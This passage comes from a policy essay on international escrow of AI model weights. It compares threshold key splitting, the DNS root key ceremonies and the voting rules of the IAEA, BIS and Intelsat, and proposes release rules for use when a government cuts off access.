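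A government with authority over enough holders can compel them to hand over their shares, without stealing anything. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese system that links AI agents to the people behind them. One agency knows the people's identities and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Some of the authors work for organisations that run the system, but they accept that a state able to compel both agencies can still link agents to people. They point out that a threshold scheme has the same weakness when all the holders are in one jurisdiction.

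They also argue that orders to two agencies leave a record, whereas a purely cryptographic split may not. This matters for the nine founders because any six who had the encrypted file could combine their shares secretly, and the other three might never find out. A separate custodian could keep the file and notify all nine holders before handing it over, but it could then also block a release.

### The internet's root key ceremonies

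People from many countries have shared control of the root key of the Domain Name System since 2010. This system, which ICANN coordinates, gives computers the numerical address that matches a web address. Digital signatures let computers check that the answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts with the root key. IANA, the part of ICANN's organisation that manages the root, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices in two vaults, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About every three months, staff and outside experts meet at one of the vaults to activate the key and sign the material for the next quarter.

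| Role | What each person controls | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto officers (seven for each vault) | The metal key to a deposit box in the vault, which contains a smart card | Three of seven, to activate the root key |
| Recovery share holders (seven in total) | A share of the key that unlocks the backups | Five of seven, to restore a backup |
| Ceremony staff and safe controllers | Access to the room and the safes | Four people at a normal ceremony |

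The 21 officers and share holders listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 17 countries, including Chile, China, Sri Lanka and Tanzania. None may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, the American company that holds a second key for signing the root's daily changes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) also requires the recovery share holders to prove every year that they still have their shares. States holding shares of a model's key should do the same, or a lost share might go unnoticed until a cutoff.

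IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) estimates that if 5% of the people are dishonest, the chance of a dishonest group large enough to misuse the key is less than one in a million. This calculation also assumes that one person's dishonesty doesn't make another's more likely. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, which means that much of the remaining protection comes from the staff roles, whose holders mostly share an employer.

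The ceremonies have a good record overall. ICANN (2024) announced that outside auditors had found no exceptions in the management of the key for the fourteenth year in a row. Most of the problems have been mundane.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, a lock on one of the safes failed, and a locksmith took two days to drill into the safe. One of the crypto officers recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that three officers could stay a few extra days, so the ceremony could take place there on 15 February. A weight escrow that needed people to travel to a vault could lose several days of a short cutoff in the same way.

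The pandemic then kept the officers at home. Four of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who stood in for them at the ceremony in April, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The staff produced nine months of signatures at once instead of the usual three, and had considered drilling open the boxes, The Register (2020) reported. This was a sensible response, and ICANN was open about it, but it gave one organisation the keys of several people. States holding shares of a model's key might do something similar in an emergency, so their agreement should specify who may act for an absent holder.

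The officers would be little protection against the US government. Their smart cards stay in the vaults, every card has the same published PIN, and the authorities could drill open the boxes. The officers mainly restrain ICANN's own staff. In 2008, the US Commerce Department published an option closer to MacAskill's, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several organisations would each hold a share of the root key itself. The system that followed has one operator and two American vaults.

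A supplier caused the most expensive problem. In April 2023, IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) disclosed that the maker of the devices holding the root key was leaving the business. The devices could not transfer the key to another manufacturer's product. IANA was due to create the next root key on them that month, but ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) set out a plan to replace that key with one created on devices from Thales, a French company. The new key took over on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), the change went as planned, although ICANN received reports that it had affected some systems.

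Verisign's *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* explains that Verisign had relied on the same manufacturer for its separate key and also moved to Thales. The two organisations therefore shared a supplier despite having separate keys, and they still do. ICANN had noticed a smaller version of this risk when it bought devices with different manufacturing dates, in case one batch had faulty batteries. Under a 6-of-9 rule, no manufacturer should supply more than three of the holders, because four failed devices would block a release.

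A stolen root key would do less lasting damage than stolen weights, since IANA says it can publish a temporary replacement within 48 hours. The ceremonies also have no powerful opponents. No government appears to have tried to stop one, so the ceremonies' record doesn't show how the key holders would behave if a government tried.

### What splitting cannot do

Once six holders have unlocked a version of the model, the threshold scheme no longer protects it. Whoever controls the machine that decrypts the weights can copy them, and the three holders who disagreed can't lock them again. Thieves would probably target the beneficiary's data centre. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights. A small beneficiary state might not have a security service strong enough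 to provide that help.

MacAskill's project would face this problem every day, because it would run its models as well as store them. The weights have to be readable in a working data centre, so if the US government seized one, it might get them without any share of the key. The kill switches are supposed to prevent this, but the other founders would have to notice the seizure and react before anyone copied the weights. Splitting the key is much better suited to a deposit that stays locked unless there is a cutoff.

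Holding a key also doesn't give a state the computing power to run the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The eight founders other than the United States therefore have at most 10% between them. That should easily cover the 3,700 chips in the earlier example of a service for 10 million people. But the founders' chips already have other users, so the key holders would have to reserve some before a cutoff.

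Splitting the key also can't stop the depositor from sending a bad model. In Shamir's basic method, the holders have to trust the dealer to give them correct shares. Later methods let them check that their shares are consistent, or create the key together so that no dealer knows it. But nine valid shares could still unlock an outdated or sabotaged model, so a team that all the holders trust has to test each version and watch the depositor encrypt it. During the test, a readable copy exists outside the developer's systems, which makes this the best opportunity to steal it.

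### How far protected hardware helps

Hardware security modules hold the root key. They are never connected to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). If a state kept its share in such a module, a burglar who stole the device would probably get nothing. But a saboteur who set off the tamper protection in four of the nine modules would leave too few shares to unlock the model. Each holder therefore needs a backup of its share in a different building.

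The strongest modules can also be hard to find. IANA chose its old ones partly because no other suitable device had the highest certification then available. Since the maker of those modules left the market, IANA has also allowed modules certified to the third of four levels under a newer standard.

A security module protects a key but can't run a frontier model. The beneficiary would need AI chips with confidential computing to do that. The holders' modules could replace a single custodian's key server and unlock a model only for chips that six states had approved.

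Scher and Thiergart warned that a well-resourced state might still defeat the chips' protection, but it only has to last as long as the model is valuable. If a good laboratory needed a year to extract the weights, the protection would be adequate for a model that free alternatives would match in eight months.

The holders would also have to decide how long their approval lasts. If the chips needed new approval from six states every month, any four could switch the model off after the release by refusing, and the United States would need to persuade only three others. The beneficiary should insist that a single approval lasts for as long as it uses that version of the model.

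## Who votes on a release

The parties have to agree on who may order a release, however they store the weights and divide the keys. Most international bodies leave such decisions to a board on which member states vote. A custodian could copy the IAEA, where every board member has one vote, or the BIS, where six countries have permanent seats. It could also copy Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in 1964, whose members had votes in proportion to their use of the satellites.

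### Three boards to copy

| | IAEA | BIS | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 35 | Up to 18 | One for each large user, with smaller users sharing | About 20, on the same principle |
| Who fills them | The outgoing board picks 13, and all members elect 22 | Six central-bank governors sit by right and jointly appoint one more director; the board elects up to 11 others | Members with a large enough share | Members with a large enough share |
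| Votes | One each | One each | By use, about 60% for the United States | By use, at most 40% for any member |
| Important decisions | Two thirds, for the budget | Two thirds of the board and four of the six permanent governors, for changes to its statutes or capital | The United States plus 12.5% | Two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
| Veto | None | Any central bank, over business in its own currency | The United States | None |

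The IAEA's outgoing board gives ten of its 13 seats to the members most advanced in atomic technology, and the others to the most advanced member in each region not represented among those ten. Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026) traces the arrangement to negotiations in 1956. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, argued that the agency could not exist without producers and should give them seats by right. India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would amount to a new colonialism. Depositors and beneficiaries of a weight escrow would probably have much the same argument.

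No country can veto a decision of the IAEA's board. In November 2024 Britain, France and Germany pushed for a resolution against Iran. Iran's foreign minister telephoned his counterparts in six countries on the board, including Brazil and South Africa, to warn against it, according to Iran International. The board passed it by 19 votes to three, with Russia and China voting against. The Director General decides who may draw on the fuel bank, but the IAEA's statute puts him under the board's control, so a simple majority could presumably order him to refuse.

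Changing the board itself is much harder. In 1999 members approved an enlargement from 35 seats to 43, but it is still not in force, according to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*. Two thirds of all members must formally accept it. By 2025 only 68 had, and the number required had risen to 120 because more states had joined.

Kazakhstan stores the agency's uranium, but for most of the fuel bank's life it was ineligible for election to the agency's governing board. States are elected through regional groups, and Kazakhstan had spent some 30 years trying to join one. In 2023 the General Conference, where every member votes, backed states without a group by 99 votes to two, but it could only "encourage" the groups to be flexible. Kazakhstan joined a group after the 2025 conference, where it had threatened to contest a seat that the Philippines expected to fill.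 A state that offers to host a weight vault should therefore settle the question of its own seat on the governing board before it signs the agreement.

The governors of the central banks of Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States always sit on the board of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Until 2019 each could also appoint a second director, which gave their countries up to 12 of 21 seats. Those countries now hold seven of 18. The change needed the consent of the six governments still party to the bank's founding treaty (BIS 2017). The United States was not one of them, because private American banks had taken part in the founding instead of the US government. Switzerland, which hosts the bank, was one of the six, so it could have blocked the reform despite having no permanent seat.

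The bank's statutes, printed in the BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019), also contain a veto that does not depend on seats. Before the bank does business in a currency, it must give that currency's central bank a chance to object, and an objection stops the transaction. The US Federal Reserve can therefore block dollar business on its own. But a central bank that did not object when the BIS brought money into its market cannot object to the BIS withdrawing it, unless it set conditions at the start. A weight escrow should copy this exception. The depositor's government could refuse a deposit or attach conditions to it, but would then have no say over a release that met those conditions.

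### How the American share of Intelsat fell

Intelsat gave one country far more formal power than the other two boards did. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the founders estimated each member's use from its international telephone traffic and its domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including domestic calls favoured the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The US share of the votes started at 60.1%, on Forethought's figures, and could not fall below 50.5% as more countries joined. COMSAT, a private company set up by the US government, cast these votes and managed the satellites. It had ordered the first satellite before any other country signed.

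Important decisions needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American ones, so at least one European member had to agree. If 60 days passed without agreement on certain matters, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%. Australia, Canada and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it.

The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate them later. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% regardless of use, and COMSAT lost its management role by 1979. The United States had to accept a smaller say even though it had the best satellites. With 40% of the vote, it could keep the others from reaching two thirds. But a decision could also pass if all but three of the governors supported it, regardless of their voting shares, so the United States needed three allies to block one.

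Under the text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, each member's votes were still based on the part of its investment that came from its use of the satellites. By 1996 COMSAT held 19%, still the largest single share, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. COMSAT's share did not fall steadily. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reported a rise of about two points in one year.

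Intelsat's formula would work differently for model weights. The United States was both the main supplier and the main user of satellites, but an escrow's suppliers and users are different parties. Votes based on use would give control to the beneficiary states, while votes based on supply would give it to the depositors.

### Why votes are not the same as power

Suppose three states have 45, 45 and 10 votes, and a decision needs more than half. Any two of them can pass it and none can do so alone, so the state with 10 votes is as powerful as the others. If the rule changes to two thirds, the two large states must agree and no longer need the small one, so its 10 votes cannot affect any result.

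A common measure of voting power, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, counts the winning groups in which a member is decisive, meaning that the group would lose if that member left. Under the simple majority, each state is decisive in two of the three possible pairs and nobody is decisive when all three agree, so each has a third of the power. Under the two-thirds rule, the large states have half each and the small one has none.

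If three states hold 52, 24 and 24 votes, the largest has all the power under a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule it needs one of the others, and its share of power on the Banzhaf measure falls to three fifths, but the other two still cannot pass anything without it. The measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it understates the influence of a state that can put pressure on the others.

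### The Forethought voting rules

MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, published by Forethought, uses Intelsat as its model. The United States would have 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries that agree not to train frontier models, and offers the last 23% to other countries and to companies.

Votes are proportional to shares, so the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Releasing weights is a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The others together have at most 48% of the votes, so they could never order a release without the United States.

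The United States would also need votes from others. Its 52% and the other founders' 15% come to 67%, which is barely enough. If one founder of average size refused, the rest would need votes from outside the group.

However, companies' shares carry no votes, and the plan doesn't specify whether to recalculate the percentages without them. If companies bought 22% of the shares and only the remaining 78% counted, the American 52% would be exactly two thirds of the vote. The United States would then need only the agreement of five other founders. The draft treaty attached to the plan omits that condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, so with this count the United States could release a model's weights or even amend the treaty alone. This is probably an oversight, because MacAskill wants to prevent any one country from controlling the project.

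The plan's separate rule for decrypting the weights counts founders instead of votes, so six of them could satisfy it without the United States. But they would have no authority to release the decrypted weights, and the draft treaty omits the decryption rule. A founder such as Germany that feared an American cutoff would hold part of a working key but have no right to use it. If six founders used their shares anyway, Washington could treat it as theft, so some of them might refuse to take part.

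A cutoff would not need a vote. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop its models, and the US Commerce Department could send those companies a letter like the June 2026 letter without asking the board.

To protect the founders, the treaty would have to include the decryption rule and allow six of them to use it once an agreed test shows that access has stopped. Countries outside the nine would need a right to receive the weights.

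They might hope to win such terms later. The draft promises new arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever comes first, much as the United States promised to renegotiate Intelsat. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make that trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

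### Three boards for a weight custodian

A custodian could have nine seats and decide by simple majority, so a release needs five votes. It could instead have two chambers, one for depositors and one for beneficiaries, and require a majority in each.

| Board | Who can force a release | Who can block one | Would a depositor join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors have five of nine seats | Depositors | Depositors | Yes, because it keeps control |
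| Beneficiaries have five of nine seats | Beneficiaries, if all five agree | Depositors, with one beneficiary's help | Probably not, because others could release its model at any time |
| Two chambers that must both agree | Neither side alone | Either side | Yes, because it keeps a veto |

A board controlled by depositors could still help if a developer went bankrupt. It would be little use against a government that ordered a cutoff and controlled most of the depositors' seats. If the depositors came from several countries, those from other countries could outvote that government, but the government would then have less reason to join.

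Beneficiaries with five seats would have less control than they seem to. If each is 80% likely to vote for a release despite pressure from the depositor's government, and they decide independently, all five will do so only 33% of the time. With six seats they would get five votes about 66% of the time, and with seven seats about 85%. But a depositor would object even more to a board with seven beneficiaries, because they might declare a price rise to be a cutoff and vote themselves a copy of its model.

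A two-chamber board works well for decisions that both sides want to get right, such as approving a new vault or changing the budget. But when a release is contested, it gives the depositor's government the veto that the escrow is supposed to remove. Such a board would almost certainly have released nothing in June 2026.

The two-chamber board becomes much more useful if release is the default. The custodian would release the weights once an agreed test showed a cutoff, such as 72 hours without responses to ordinary customer accounts, unless both chambers voted to stop the release. The beneficiaries could not start a release by vote. A depositor could not block one alone, but it could always prevent one by keeping the service running, so a depositor with no plans for a cutoff would give up very little.

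Washington would probably still object that a dangerous fault might force it to switch a model off quickly. The parties could allow short safety suspensions, but even a three-week exception would have covered all 18 days of the June order. Letting the depositor keep an older model running in the meantime would be safer, provided the beneficiaries had agreed beforehand that it was good enough.

The World Trade Organization has used a similar default since 1995. It adopts a ruling on a trade dispute unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But the United States refused to approve new judges for the appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few left to hear a case. Losing governments could then block a ruling by appealing it. Anyone who certifies cutoffs for a weight custodian should therefore stay in office until a successor takes over.

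### Control through funding

A government that is outvoted can still stop paying. Under the IAEA's statute, a member loses its right to vote only when its unpaid contributions reach the total due for the previous two years, and the General Conference can let it keep voting if the delay was beyond its control. A member with no earlier debt could therefore withhold its money for more than a year and keep voting. The budget also needs a two-thirds majority on the board, so slightly more than a third of the votes cast can delay it.

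When the United States stopped funding UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, over a membership vote, it damaged the agency without reversing the decision. In October 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. American laws from the early 1990s forbade funding a UN agency that did this, so the United States immediately stopped paying its share, 22% of the budget. UNESCO froze hiring and cut programmes, but Palestine remained a member throughout. The United States kept its vote until November 2013, two years after it stopped paying.

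A weight custodian would be more vulnerable because its deposit needs constant maintenance. If it spent $15 million a year on 30 specialists and lost 22% of that money, it could no longer pay six of them. It might have to skip the tests on a new version or leave a shift unguarded, and within months the deposit could be out of date. A government could therefore defeat the escrow by withholding money, without voting against a release. Late payment is also easier to excuse than a veto, since legislatures often pass budgets late for unrelated reasons.

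The BIS's funding is harder to cut off because it comes from the profits of its banking business, and the BIS pays its members dividends. But the Federal Reserve could reduce those profits by objecting to new dollar business. Intelsat raised money from its members' investments and from charges for using the satellites, so a member that stopped paying risked losing its own service. Beneficiary states could fund a custodian that runs the models in the same way, but one that only stored the weights would have nothing to sell until there was a cutoff.

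It would be better to collect the vault's money in advance, as the IAEA did for its fuel bank. The same $150 million would pay the 30 specialists for ten years but would not cover the vault or its machines. The contributors should give up any right to take the money back or to approve each year's spending. The custodian should keep the money in more than one currency and country, because a government can freeze an account as easily as withhold a payment.

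### A small expert board

A board of perhaps five specialists could replace the states' representatives. The specialists could meet within hours and examine a deposit's test results themselves, whereas diplomats would have to ask their governments what to do. The specialists would also have less reason to trade a release for concessions on tariffs or defence. Depositors might trust them more than a board of beneficiary states, because those states would be judging their own claims.

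The BIS comes fairly close to this. Its statutes bar government officials and legislators from the board, except for central-bank governors. But they also require the jointly appointed director to share a nationality with one of the six permanent governors. That director now appears to be John Williams of the New York Fed. The BIS also lists Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve as a director, so the United States has two seats and China has one.

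Experts may share their government's view of what is dangerous without being instructed to, even if nationality plays no part in the rules. On the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, each government appoints three of the nine judges, and the other three come from other countries. In 1984 two Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague whom Iran accused of bias. The tribunal went on to decide thousands of claims, but both governments clearly cared who the judges were.

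The problem would be worse for AI because many of the people who understand frontier models are American or work for American companies. An American expert might face prosecution at home for approving a release that the US government had forbidden. The US government could also punish foreign experts, as it did in 2025 when it sanctioned individual judges of the International Criminal Court. On a board of five, a government would need to frighten only three people to block a release, and fewer if some members already agreed with it.

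Experts are easier to defend if they answer only factual questions, such as whether a deposit is genuine and whether access has stopped. States could decide in advance what follows from each answer. The founding agreement could limit each country to one expert, bar citizens of the depositor's country from ruling on a cutoff by that country's government, and give each expert a single fixed term so that nobody seeks reappointment. It could also draw the five experts for each case by lot from a list of 30, so that a government planning a cutoff would not know in advance whom to pressure.
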